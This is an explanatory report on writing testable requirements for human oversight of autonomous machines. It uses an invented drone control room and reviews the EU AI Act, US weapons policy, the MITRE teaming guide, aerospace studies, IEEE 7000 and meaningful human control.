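# Scalable and ethical design requirements for human-machine collaboration systems

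## What is a human-machine collaboration system, and what is asked of it as it grows?

A human-machine collaboration system divides a task between people and machines that act partly on their own. Examples include a reactor control room, a fleet of delivery drones supervised by a few people, and a software company where AI agents write and test fixes for reported bugs. Many of these machines can now work for long stretches without help, which gives their owners a reason to have each person supervise more of them.

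As a human-machine collaboration system grows, it should be both scalable and ethical. Scalable means that it keeps working acceptably as it grows. Ethical covers many things, including at least that people can still correct machine decisions that might hurt someone. Some laws already require this kind of human oversight. Both requirements are easy to write into a contract but hard to check, partly because of the vocabulary used to describe them.

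### Tools, supervised machines and teammates

Researchers use the term "human-autonomy team" for one or more people and one or more partly autonomous machines that work interdependently on a shared task. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which describes a method for designing robots that work with people, divides this interdependence into hard dependencies, where one party cannot do its part without the other, and soft ones, where help only makes the work go better. Soft dependencies include a warning or a remark that it has started to rain.

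*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) uses aviation to contrast a tool with a teammate. An autopilot is a tool. Although it makes sophisticated decisions about stability, the pilot treats it as part of the plane's controls and sets a heading much as one picks a floor in a lift. The same pilot would probably recoil if an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. The drone would have to notice threats, choose responses and communicate with the pilot, who would have to plan around it as one does with a teammate.

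Supervisory control lies between the two. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) takes its definition from the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in which a person gives a computer intermittent subgoals, the computer handles the continuous control, and the person monitors what it reports. The supervisor plans the task, programs the machine, watches it, intervenes when necessary and learns for the next time. Designers usually fix the division of work in advance, whereas in a team it shifts during the work.

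Industry uses both supervisory control and collaboration. A warehouse cart may choose its own goals and steer around people, but nobody works directly with it, and a shift manager who watches a dozen carts on a screen is exercising supervisory control. A robot in a manufacturing cell that continuously exchanges workpieces with a person is collaborating, because each has to time its movements to the other's.

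The same software product can move from one category to another within a day. Code completion, which offers a programmer the next line, is a tool. A programmer who gives an agent ten bug reports in the evening and reads the results in the morning is supervising. The work becomes teamwork when the agent reports that two of the fixes conflict, and the programmer's answer changes both the agent's plan and the programmer's own work.

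The line between a tool and a teammate is not sharp. Lyons and colleagues list five requirements for a human-autonomy team: a machine with the capability and authority to act, communication, a machine whose intentions people can understand, a shared understanding of the task and of who does what, and interdependence. But they concede that the line between automation and autonomy "lies in the eye of the human beholder". In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) argue that the usual definitions are too abstract to distinguish a teammate from a tool. They sorted 53 experimental papers and found that the same name covered five main types of team. In the most common type, a single AI assists a single human, who makes the final decision, so findings about this type may have little bearing on a fleet of machines.

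Calling a system a team doesn't put anyone in control of it either. Tsamados and colleagues favour teaming over pure supervision for today's general-purpose AI models, but they acknowledge that research on teaming focuses more on performance than on human control. Most systems that must be shown to be safe therefore keep a supervisor, the person who directs or oversees the machines and can change or stop what they do.

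### What people need from a machine teammate

Johnson and colleagues reduce what people and machines need from each other to three properties. Observability means others can see the relevant parts of a machine's status and of what it knows about the task and surroundings. Predictability means others can rely on the machine's actions when planning their own. Directability means others can change its behaviour, by an order or something milder such as a suggestion. All three apply in both directions, so the machine also needs some understanding of what the person is doing.

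One example of human-machine collaboration is the walking robot in *A Fast, Autonomous, Bipedal Walking Behavior over Rapid Regions* (2022). The operator sets a goal, and software plans a path for the robot's body and then its individual footsteps. After each plan, the software stops and displays the result so the operator can see what the robot is about to do. The operator can then approve the plan, or reject it and have the software plan again.

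Two stops per walk take little of an operator's time with one robot, but with twenty robots they could fill the operator's day. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to aim for *sufficient* observability, predictability and directability, since too much information can be as big a problem as too little. How much is sufficient will depend on how many machines need the same person's attention. The person needs enough to maintain situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

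### The quarrel over the word "team"

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023) would rather not use the word "collaboration" for machines at all. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, they argue that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, capable of comparable intentional action, moral agency or responsibility. A machine may have wide freedom in how it pursues a goal, but a human always chooses the goal. In a workplace, that human is likely to be the employer, whose interests may differ from those of the employee working with the machine.

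The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman worries about a more practical matter, whether users can take responsibility for their machines. He wants "supertools" that are powerful but predictable enough for users to do so (McCarthy, 2024, *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*). *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026) offers some evidence for this worry. Designers and developers interviewed for it described confusion over who owned an error when they treated a language model as a teammate. Some delayed or avoided capable systems because they could not settle who was accountable. Treating the model as a teammate worked well for them in brainstorming, where a human clearly still made the final judgement.

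Defenders reply that team members need not be equals. *Applying HCAI in developing effective human-AI teaming* (2023) notes that human teams, too, contain members with unequal authority and responsibility. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* gives the example of an adult and a child who rob a bank together. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises. They are collaborating, and the adult is the one to hold responsible.

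That reply seems right but incomplete. "Team" fairly describes who depends on whom, but it is a poor guide to who is accountable for the result, and it doesn't address the point about the employer.

### A control room for delivery drones

An invented example will make the rest easier to pin down. A company flies 120 parcel drones over a city, with twelve supervisors on duty in one control room. Its supervision ratio, the number of machines for each supervisor, is therefore ten to one. (One can also state the ratio in machine decisions per hour for each supervisor, and the difference will matter.)

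A drone flies for 29 minutes on average before it meets something its software cannot resolve, such as a crane across the route or a garden that may have a child in it. It then hovers and sends the supervisor a request with a camera picture and a proposed action, which is wrong one time in forty. Handing a decision to a person in this way is called escalation. The supervisor needs one minute on average to look, decide and reply. If no reply arrives within two minutes, the drone carries out its proposal. Engineers would call the 29 minutes the drone's neglect time, which is how long it can work unattended before its performance falls below a set level. The one minute is its interaction time, which is how long a person needs to bring it back to acceptable performance.

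The company wants to give each supervisor twenty drones and keep six supervisors on duty instead of twelve.

| For each supervisor, on average | Today | Under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | 10 | 20 |
| Requests per hour | 20 | 40 |
| Minutes per hour spent answering | 20 | 40 |
| Wrong proposals per eight-hour shift | 4 | 8 |

On paper, the plan still leaves twenty free minutes in every hour. A manager might conclude from this that one person could handle thirty drones. That figure would be an estimate of fan-out, the largest number of machines one person can operate at once without performance falling below a set level.

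### Four kinds of growth

The company's plan increases the number of machines per person. This is the kind of growth people usually mean, and the easiest to see on a staffing chart.

Decisions per hour can rise even if the company adds no drones. If it moves into denser streets and each drone sends four requests an hour instead of two, ten drones produce forty requests, the same load the table shows for twenty. A cap on drones per person would not prevent this. Tsamados and colleagues see this as a central difficulty with general-purpose AI models, which process data at a speed and scale that people cannot monitor, interpret and correct in time.

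A system also grows when its owner links more people and machines together. Suppose the company joins its control room to those of two other cities, so that any free supervisor can take any request. This evens out the workload, but supervisors now judge gardens in places they have never seen, and the company needs software to sort the requests by urgency. Johnson and colleagues describe how one dependency can create another. A blind person relies on a guide dog to navigate, and so also needs to control where the dog leads. Similarly, the company will need someone to check how the software sorts the requests.

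Finally, the company may fly the same drones in new settings, such as over a harbour or at night. Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assured Autonomy*, the report of a workshop series on autonomous systems, that a safety argument is useful only in its intended context, under the assumed environment and faults. The old evidence therefore no longer covers the drones in these new settings, even if their number stays the same.

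Any of these kinds of growth can break a requirement that the system used to meet. Suppose a supervisor must answer every request within two minutes. On a calm day, the supervisor may manage this with ten drones. But if a gust front causes every drone to send a request at once, and each answer takes one minute, the supervisor can answer only two in time. Eight drones in a fleet of ten would then act on their own proposals, as would eighteen in a fleet of twenty. The supervisor's average workload of forty busy minutes an hour doesn't reflect these surges.

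Percentages can also hide the effects of growth. Suppose supervisors catch 95 per cent of wrong proposals, whatever the size of the fleet. The 120 drones make 48 wrong proposals in eight hours, of which 2.4 on average slip through. With 1,200 drones, 24 would slip through. Both fleets meet a requirement to catch 95 per cent, though people living under the flight paths may notice the increase in missed errors.

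Laboratory experiments provide limited evidence about systems with larger numbers of humans and AIs. In 34 of the papers that Hughes and Habli reviewed, one human worked with one AI. None of the experiments combined several humans with several AIs, and the most AIs that worked with one person were five to seven players in a video game.

### When human judgement is preserved

A human-machine collaboration system should preserve human judgement as it grows. Human judgement is preserved when a person has the time, information, competence and authority to correct a wrong machine decision, and does so in practice.

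In the control room, the supervisor has enough time if the request arrives with enough of the two minutes left, and enough information if the picture shows the whole garden, including the corner where the child is. Competence is the ability to tell from that picture whether a landing is safe, and authority is the power to cancel the delivery without having to explain the lost parcel to a manager afterwards. If any of these is missing, having a human on duty makes little difference.

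Other lists are similar. Van Diggelen (2019), in *Applying team design patterns to achieve meaningful human control*, asks that the human have freedom of choice, influence over the system's behaviour, time to decide, sufficient understanding of the situation and the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do. Meaningful human control is a broader ideal, which requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons and that its outcomes be traceable to people who understand their role.

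Such lists describe what a person *could* do. The words "in practice does so" are needed because people who can object may still accept a bad proposal, for instance out of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Counting how often supervisors overrule the drones is not enough to tell whether they would reject a bad proposal, because a supervisor who never overrules anything may be inattentive or may have seen only correct proposals during that shift.

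### From a demand to a requirement

A requirement is a statement of what a system must do and under which conditions, precise enough for someone to check. "Supervisors shall maintain effective oversight of the drones at all times" does not qualify, because two honest inspectors could watch the same shift and disagree about whether the company had complied.

A testable version of the same demand might state that, with twenty drones per supervisor and in the last two hours of an eight-hour shift, supervisors shall correct at least 95 per cent of seeded wrong proposals before the two-minute limit and reject no more than 5 per cent of correct ones. Seeded proposals are machine errors that testers insert on purpose to see whether the supervisor catches them. Without the limit on false rejections, a supervisor who refused everything would meet the requirement. The 95 per cent threshold is a choice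 that someone has to justify.

Topcu and colleagues call the lack of actionable and unambiguous requirements a significant bottleneck for verification, which checks that a system meets its written requirements. Validation checks that the system works for its purpose with real users. The control room could pass verification on every figure above and still fail validation if the testers' seeded errors all involved lorries parked on the landing spot, but the drones' errors in real gardens involved washing lines.

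## What do laws, standards and engineering guides already require?

Designers writing requirements for human judgement can draw on a European law, a US military directive, European aviation guidance and an engineering guide whose general requirements they can adapt. All four provide for human oversight in some form. If the system will grow, it also matters whether they limit the supervision ratio, require a test with real users, and require a new test when the system grows.

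### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act sets design requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as sorting job applications (listed in Annex III), or because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or medical device (Annex I). The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it.

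*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, override or reverse its output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

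This covers much of what it takes to preserve human judgement, but Article 14 does not specify how long an overseer should have for a decision. One could argue, probably correctly, that oversight without enough time isn't "effective", but the article contains no figure for an inspector to check. Time is also the first thing overseers lose when their employer gives them more machines to supervise.

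Article 14 also concerns what overseers are able to do rather than what they actually do. A provider that supplied a stop button and a training module on automation bias could fairly claim to have met two of the requirements, even if no overseer ever pressed the button.

The Act does set a number for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which picks people out at a distance, for example by comparing faces from a street camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This rule doesn't limit how many matches each person checks. If two officers each had to check 960 matches in an eight-hour shift, they would have thirty seconds per match, and the deployer would still meet the two-person minimum. A wide exception also removes the two-person check in law enforcement,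 migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

### What it asks of deployers

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the deployer's duties. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures. A deployer could read this as permission to decide how many people are on duty.

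The one way to set a binding limit on how many machines a person oversees is through the provider's instructions. If the instructions give a limit of ten, a deployer that assigns twenty is not following them. But neither article requires the provider to state a limit, and a provider that sells its system as a way to save labour has a reason not to.

Neither article requires a test with real users. Article 9 of the Act does require providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they define in advance. Overseers do not have to take part in these tests, so a provider could test the software thoroughly without learning anything about the people who will oversee it.

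Under the Act, a provider needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" of the system, but a deployer that gives each person more machines may not have modified the system. According to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing, some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. These are public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for purposes such as credit ratings or life insurance pricing. The assessment covers how often they intend to use the system and how people will oversee it, and they must keep it up to date. A bank that tripled the number of AI decisions per employee would probably have to revise its assessment, but it wouldn't have to run a new test.

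### When the rules apply, and the missing standard

As of early December 2026, the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply to anyone. The EU had planned to phase them in from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that this amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

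Under the amended Article 111, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market by then only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore install a system in November 2027, double the number of machines per overseer in 2029, and argue that the design had not changed. A court might reject that argument if it counts staffing as part of the design.

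The legislators gave delayed standards as one reason for the postponement. Standards can supply the detail that the Act leaves out. According to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, systems that follow a harmonised standard gain a legal presumption of conformity once the EU has published the standard in its Official Journal. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two European standards organisations, adopted exceptional measures to have the key AI standards ready by the end of 2026. They asked for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

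The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is at the draft stage. The German standards body DIN lists the draft in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with a publication date of 7 August 2026 and a public enquiry ending on 7 October. The draft contains terminology, requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and DIN describes it as not specific to any sector. With that scope, it seems unlikely to specify how many drones, X-rays or loan applications one person can oversee.

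McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that the law requires a competent overseer but that nobody explains exactly how to provide one. This is a fair description of the Act itself, but a little harsh given that a draft standard is in circulation.

### "Appropriate" human judgement in US weapons policy

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapon systems. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

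The directive distinguishes three kinds of weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. Human-supervised weapons let an operator monitor and halt an engagement. Autonomous weapons, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. In every case, the human judgement can lie in an earlier decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, so a person need not approve every shot.

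A US government white paper of August 2018 called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. One argument for this flexibility is that a ship's crew may have seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while the planners of an air strike may have days, so any fixed rule would suit one of them badly. However, "appropriate" has the same defect as "effective" when used as a requirement, because inspectors could disagree about whether a weapon complied. In practice, senior officials decide, and they must approve the covered systems before formal development and again before fielding.

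The directive's testing requirements are firmer. Evaluators must establish that a weapon works as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must also complete an engagement within the time and area that its commander and operators intended, or else break off or request more operator input. Testers can check this escalation requirement. The department must also provide adequate training and an interface that trained operators can readily understand.

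Evaluators must retest the weapon after its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. This makes the directive the only binding instrument here that explicitly ties a new test to a change in the machine's behaviour. But the tests are mainly about the weapon and have no pass mark for the operator's judgement. Giving one operator twice as many weapons probably would not count as a change to any weapon's operating state.

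The 2023 version was still current policy in spring 2026. The deputy defence secretary may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", but the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the department to notify Congress of any such waiver.

### The MITRE guide's general requirements

Engineers need something more specific than "effective" or "appropriate". McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues tried to provide it in their *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (2018). Most of them worked at MITRE, a nonprofit company that runs research centres for the US government. They had noticed that designers of operational systems rarely used the large published literature on human-machine teaming, so they condensed it into general requirements under ten themes. Their literature search dates from 2016 and 2017, before today's AI agents existed.

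Three of the themes are observability, predictability and directability, with much the same meanings as in Johnson and colleagues. "Directing attention" concerns what a machine should alert people to and when, and "information presentation" concerns how the machine should display information. "Exploring the solution space" means the machine offers several distinct options and helps people compare them. An adaptable machine copes with unexpected situations. Calibrated trust means people know when to rely on the machine and when to watch it more closely, and common ground means people and machines share their goals and assumptions. The remaining theme, "design process", contains advice for designers.

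Some of the general requirements are easier to test than others. One is that the machine "shall provide the operator the capability to override the automation". A tester can get a clear result in a minute by trying the override, but that result doesn't show whether a busy supervisor would use the override in time.

Another requirement, more relevant to the control room, is that the machine "shall direct attention with enough time to allow the operator to intervene effectively". A designer can make this testable by defining the event, the time and the intervention. For the delivery drones, the designer might write that every request shall reach a supervisor who is free to answer it with at least 60 of its 120 seconds left. Testers could then simulate the gust front in which every drone sends a request at once. Since a supervisor can reach only two requests in time, the company would learn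 that it fails the requirement even before it expands.

The guide also requires the machine to behave predictably "under all circumstances". No test could establish this, because testers cannot try all circumstances. They could test the requirement only if it listed the circumstances.

McDermott and colleagues deliberately kept the requirements general so they would apply to anything from a vehicle to a digital assistant. A single requirement may combine several demands, and some requirements may contradict each other because no system has to meet them all. One tension is ethical as well as technical. The machine "shall not remove the human operator from the command role", yet designers should also consider giving the machine final authority over some time-critical decisions. The guide's example is a collision avoidance system that pulls an aircraft up at the last moment when it can still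 avoid hitting the ground. Two chevrons move closer together as that moment approaches, which gives the pilot a chance to act first, but the system does not need the pilot's approval to pull up. Designers must decide which other decisions, if any, should work this way.

### Tailoring the requirements to one system

McDermott and colleagues describe three steps for making the general requirements specific. Designers begin by interviewing people who do the job, at least three to five in each role, for about ninety minutes each. The designers describe the planned machine and ask about real incidents, such as a time when the person was overloaded and had to ask for help. They also ask what the person would not want a digital team member to do.

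The designers then label each useful statement in their notes with the themes it concerns. They keep enough context for the statement to make sense on its own, and avoid giving it more than two or three labels. For example, if a drone supervisor said that the picture often cuts off the corner of the garden, they might label the statement "observability" and "information presentation".

In the last step, the designers write the requirements. They can start from a general requirement and use the interviews to make it specific, or derive requirements from the interview statements. For an autonomous telescope, the general requirement that an operator can redirect the machine's tasks became two specific ones: the operator must be able to change the scan pattern, and to redirect the telescope if it starts to close its dome.

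This method is good for learning what experienced people need to see and control, but less useful for finding out how many machines they can handle. A supervisor who has only watched ten drones can describe what goes wrong in a gust, but she cannot know what share of wrong proposals she would miss with twenty, so that has to be measured.

The guide also includes an interview for evaluating existing systems, in which users rate each theme as high, medium or low and explain their answers. In a 2017 pilot on a prototype for commanding unmanned vehicles, the interview revealed that a vehicle with a failed sensor would carry on until the operator noticed. That finding is valuable, but the interview records users' opinions and does not measure how many failures they catch.

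The guide's closest equivalent to a supervision ratio is a requirement that the machine "monitor metrics of human performance that indicate when human users are becoming overloaded". In a related example, a change in the weather forces one operator to replan eight drone missions at once. The software detects the high workload and notifies the operator that it will start calculating new routes for review. This should reduce the operator's workload but does not limit it, and the operator now has to check eight machine-made plans in a hurry.

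### Aviation guidance and two aerospace case studies

The AI Act leaves most of aviation to the EU's aviation law, so Article 14 would apply to the delivery company's drones only indirectly. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, set out its approach to AI in a March 2024 concept paper, where it grades AI systems by how they share work with people. Level 1 systems assist a person, and Level 2 is human-AI teaming, which EASA divides into cooperation and collaboration. In cooperation, the system carries out tasks allocated in advance to help the user reach their own goal. In collaboration, the person and the system share awareness of the situation and can reallocate tasks as they work.

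These levels can help a designer decide how much a system needs to communicate. They describe a single working relationship and do not cover how many a person can keep up at once. The concept paper is guidance, so it does not by itself require companies to run any tests.

Moving from general guidance to one industry does not automatically produce testable requirements. *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies* (Tokadlı and Dorneich, 2023) develops requirements for an airliner with a single pilot, in which software takes over part of the second pilot's work, and for a spacecraft on its way to Mars or beyond. Neither kind of operation exists yet. A message can take twenty minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so a software assistant would have to give help that mission control could no longer give in time.

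They reviewed documents and interviewed four pilots and two former astronauts. They then modelled how people do the work today and how it would change, and used the models to derive 33 requirements for the airliner and 22 for space. Twenty pilots tried a prototype co-pilot in a flight simulator, and 44 participants tried a prototype assistant in a simulated Mars station.

In the airliner, the machine replaces a person, so the requirements have to include things the second pilot did routinely, such as noticing that the other pilot was ill. In the spacecraft, the machine mainly makes up for the distance from Earth, so it has to help the crew with faults that no written procedure covers. Both cases still led to the principle that a human should have the final say. The pilots were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible and found that they had become supervisors, but they still preferred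 a human co-pilot.

The Mars experiment shows why interfaces should be tested under high workloads as well as low ones. One version of the assistant reported its actions through a single panel of text and sound. The other gave the same information but also showed its actions graphically across the whole interface. Participants dealt with events faster using the single panel when there was little to do, but were faster with the graphical version under a high task load. A company that chooses its interface while its supervisors have few machines could therefore pick the one that works less well for them after it expands.

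Tokadlı and Dorneich merged the two sets with findings from twelve recent studies into 36 common requirements on teaming, capabilities, task allocation, interfaces and training. None of the 36 contains a numerical threshold. One requires that the machine "shall be capable of identifying the situation", which a tester cannot check until someone lists the situations. Another requires people and machines to monitor each other's performance without defining good performance. The researchers offer the requirements as a starting point to refine once the operations are better defined, and acknowledge that engineers still have to verify and validate them.

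They also point out a slower effect of reducing a crew. Novice pilots now learn by flying beside experts, which they couldn't do in a single-seat cockpit. Airlines would need another way to train pilots who are competent enough to overrule the machine.

### Ratios, user tests and growth

None of these instruments limits how many machines one person may supervise, and their provisions on testing are uneven.

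| Instrument | Limits the supervision ratio? | Requires a test with real users? | Requires a new test when the system grows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, though most biometric matches need two people | No | New assessment after a substantial modification, which may not include a staffing change |
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Realistic tests of the weapon, with no pass mark for the operator's judgement | After a change to the weapon's operating state |
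| EASA concept paper | No | Not binding | Not binding |
| MITRE guide | No | Advises evaluation with users | Advises repeated evaluation during design |
| Aerospace requirements | No | No, though users tried the prototypes | No |

A general law could not easily fix a ratio. The AI Act, for example, covers both recruitment software and lifts, and no single number could suit both. But a law could require companies to state the ratio at which they tested their system and to test again before exceeding it.

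The delivery company's plan would give each supervisor twenty drones instead of ten, without changing the drones, their software, the stop button, or the supervisors' training and authority. If all the instruments in the table applied to this plan, the company might have to update an assessment. But unless the provider's instructions set a lower limit, no binding rule would clearly require the company to check whether the supervisors still caught wrong proposals.

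Other instruments address parts of this problem. US rules for nuclear reactors set minimum numbers of licensed operators, and human readiness levels grade how ready a system is for the people who will use it. A company that has not yet decided what its supervisors should protect can use IEEE 7000, an engineering standard that offers a process for turning ethical values into requirements.

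## How is an ethical value turned into a requirement that can be tested?

Many published requirements for human-machine teams contain a value that nobody has made specific. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) sorts 361 requirements into categories. One example is that users should have "an adequate understanding of how the automated system works" so they can monitor it. How much understanding is adequate depends partly on engineering and partly on what the people affected by the system care about.

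### Value-sensitive design

Value-sensitive design, which dates from the 1990s, is the best-known method for finding out what those people care about. Designers combine three kinds of investigation, moving back and forth between them as they learn more. In the conceptual one, they work out whom the system affects and what a value such as privacy means in this setting. In the empirical one, they question or observe those people. In the technical one, they examine which features would support or undermine each value. The people affected include indirect stakeholders, who never use the system, such as a child playing next door to one of the drone company's customers.

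Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, credit the method with over 200 case studies but argue that it leaves design teams too much freedom, because it has no fixed sequence of steps that would let an outsider trace a value from an interview to a feature. Bednar and Spiekermann (2023), in *The Power of Ethics*, report another criticism, that values collected without an ethical theory may be only preferences. If most households on a street would accept some risk to other people's children in return for faster parcels, a survey would record that preference accurately, but the designers would need a reason from outside the survey to reject it.

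### IEEE 7000: from affected people to ranked values

The IEEE 7000 standard is an attempt to supply both the sequence and the theory. The engineering association IEEE approved it in 2021, and ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is the international edition. Spiekermann was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, so she writes about it as an advocate as well as an expert.

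A design team begins by describing how and where the system will operate and whom it will affect. The standard works best when the setting is known, so it is more useful for a care robot in a nursing home than for a general-purpose camera.

The team and a broad group of stakeholders then answer three questions. The first, from utilitarianism, is what good and bad effects the system would have if people used it at scale. For the drones, these might include noise, quicker deliveries of medicine and injuries in gardens. The second, from virtue ethics, is how the system would affect people's characters in the long term. Supervisors might, for example, get used to clicking "approve". The third, from duty ethics, is which principles the participants consider so important that they want to preserve them in society. One might be that a person decides before anyone is put at risk.

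The specialist who guides this work, called a Value Lead, should not let a ready-made list of values influence the answers. Spiekermann and Winkler describe students who analysed a fashion shop's system for tracking its older customers' locations. One group, which had read a list that included privacy, named privacy as the most important ethical issue. Another group visited the shop without reading the list, talked to the customers and concluded that helpfulness mattered most.

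Bednar and Spiekermann tested the three questions on 71 students, who planned a bike courier app, a smart teddy bear or a telemedicine service. The students first drew up a conventional product roadmap, a plan of future features based on technology, competitors and users' needs. They then answered the ethical questions, which produced more than three times as many ideas connected to a value as the roadmap did, not counting ideas a student had already put in the roadmap. But the students did three rounds of ethical analysis and only one of roadmapping, which probably accounts for some of the difference. The students also did not build the products, so the experiment could not show whether the products would have been more ethical.

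For one telemedicine start-up, students listed 54 ways the service might violate a value and 63 ways it might promote one. Because the list can be this long, the team groups the ideas under core values, which people typically want for their own sake, and adds anything that the law or the philosophical literature shows to be missing. Under each core value, it lists "value qualities", the particular forms the value takes in this system. For privacy, one might be informed consent.

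Executives and stakeholder representatives then rank the core values. They consider ethical guidelines, the law, and questions such as whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation treats people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can accept responsibility for the ranking. In the fashion shop, the ranking might move privacy above helpfulness, even if customers preferred the opposite order.

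### IEEE 7000: from ranked values to features

The team turns each value quality into an "ethical value requirement", if possible with a threshold that testers can check. It then identifies the threats that could prevent the system from meeting the requirement and designs a control against each one. If health or security is at stake, the team also estimates how likely each threat is and how much damage it could do, and records the risk that remains. A document called the Value Register links each value to its requirements, threats and controls through a numbered chain. After launch, the company can record in it whether the value showed up in practice, and start a new analysis if it did not.

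Some requirements concern the organisation more than the technology. The fashion shop could give customers an app with a help button, but it would also have to hire enough staff to respond. A limit on the number of drones per supervisor would also be an organisational requirement, and the register could list it beside the software requirements.

The standard does not prescribe which values to adopt, and it states that its use "cannot guarantee" an ethical system, because the result depends on the moral capabilities and choices of the people involved. It can also be demanding to apply. After a trial on UNICEF's Yoma platform, the chief technology officer estimated that it changed 80 to 85 per cent of how one designs a system, though he said he would use it again. Managers at a telemedicine company that had already settled its business purpose were less willing to change course. Managers at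 a drone company that has already budgeted for six supervisors may react similarly.

### Tracking and tracing

A team that wants to protect human control also needs to define it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) developed an influential account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Drawing on the debate about autonomous weapons, they argued that a human presence is not enough, since someone who presses a button by reflex when a light comes on is present but not in control. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold people responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is the person's own.

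Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the whole system, including its people, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. This includes how the system would respond if the facts were different. The drone would land if the garden were empty, but not if a child were there. A good record is therefore not enough to show that a system meets the condition. Their example is software that told photos of wolves from photos of huskies without a mistake. It relied on snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a drone that had learned to avoid trampolines might have a perfect record until it met a child in a garden without one.

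The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. Nobody meets this condition if the drone's programmers know that its camera misses people at dusk but think safety is the supervisors' job, and the supervisors accept that job but have never heard about the problem.

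Designers can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. Similarly, a delivery company could land its drones only on fenced pads.

Neither condition requires a supervisor to approve each landing, because the reasons the system tracks may be those of its designers or legislators. The principle that a person decides before anyone is put at risk is stricter, so a company that adopts it makes a further ethical choice. Control also does not make a system good, since a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have it fully under control.

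### Properties a designer can check

Tracking and tracing are still too abstract for an inspector. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, derived four more practical properties from them:

- The system has an explicit "moral operational design domain", which sets out where it ought to operate as well as where it can.
- People and machines have appropriate and compatible representations of what they are dealing with.
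- A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system.
- Explicit links connect the machine's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

Some of these properties are easier to check than others. A drone's moral domain might exclude school playgrounds during breaks, even though the drone is able to land there. An inspector could verify this exclusion with a map and a timetable. It is harder to check whether a supervisor and a drone have compatible representations of a garden.

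*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) turns the four properties into candidate measures of drivers' behaviour in partially automated cars and compares them with the drivers' perceptions. Drivers gave one mode of shared control higher ratings for sufficient control, understanding the vehicle and working together. Behaviour has to be measured as well as perception because a driver can feel in control without being in control.

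Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues set a stricter standard for military teams in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023), under which only humans make moral decisions, meaning decisions that affect human values. A machine may still carry out a moral decision that a person made earlier, which they call prior control. In real-time control, the person decides when the moral problem arises. Prior control gives people more time to think, but real-time control usually gives them better information. Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that the line between carrying out a decision and making one is blurred, as with a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship.

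"Team design patterns" are reusable ways to divide moral work between humans and machines. In one, a surveillance drone flies low by itself until a human notices civilians in view and decides whether to send it higher to protect their privacy. In another, the human forbids low flights over civilians before the mission, and the drone follows that rule. The first pattern needs someone to watch the pictures, which becomes harder with every added drone. The second scales better, but only if the drone can recognise civilians and the human has foreseen the situation.

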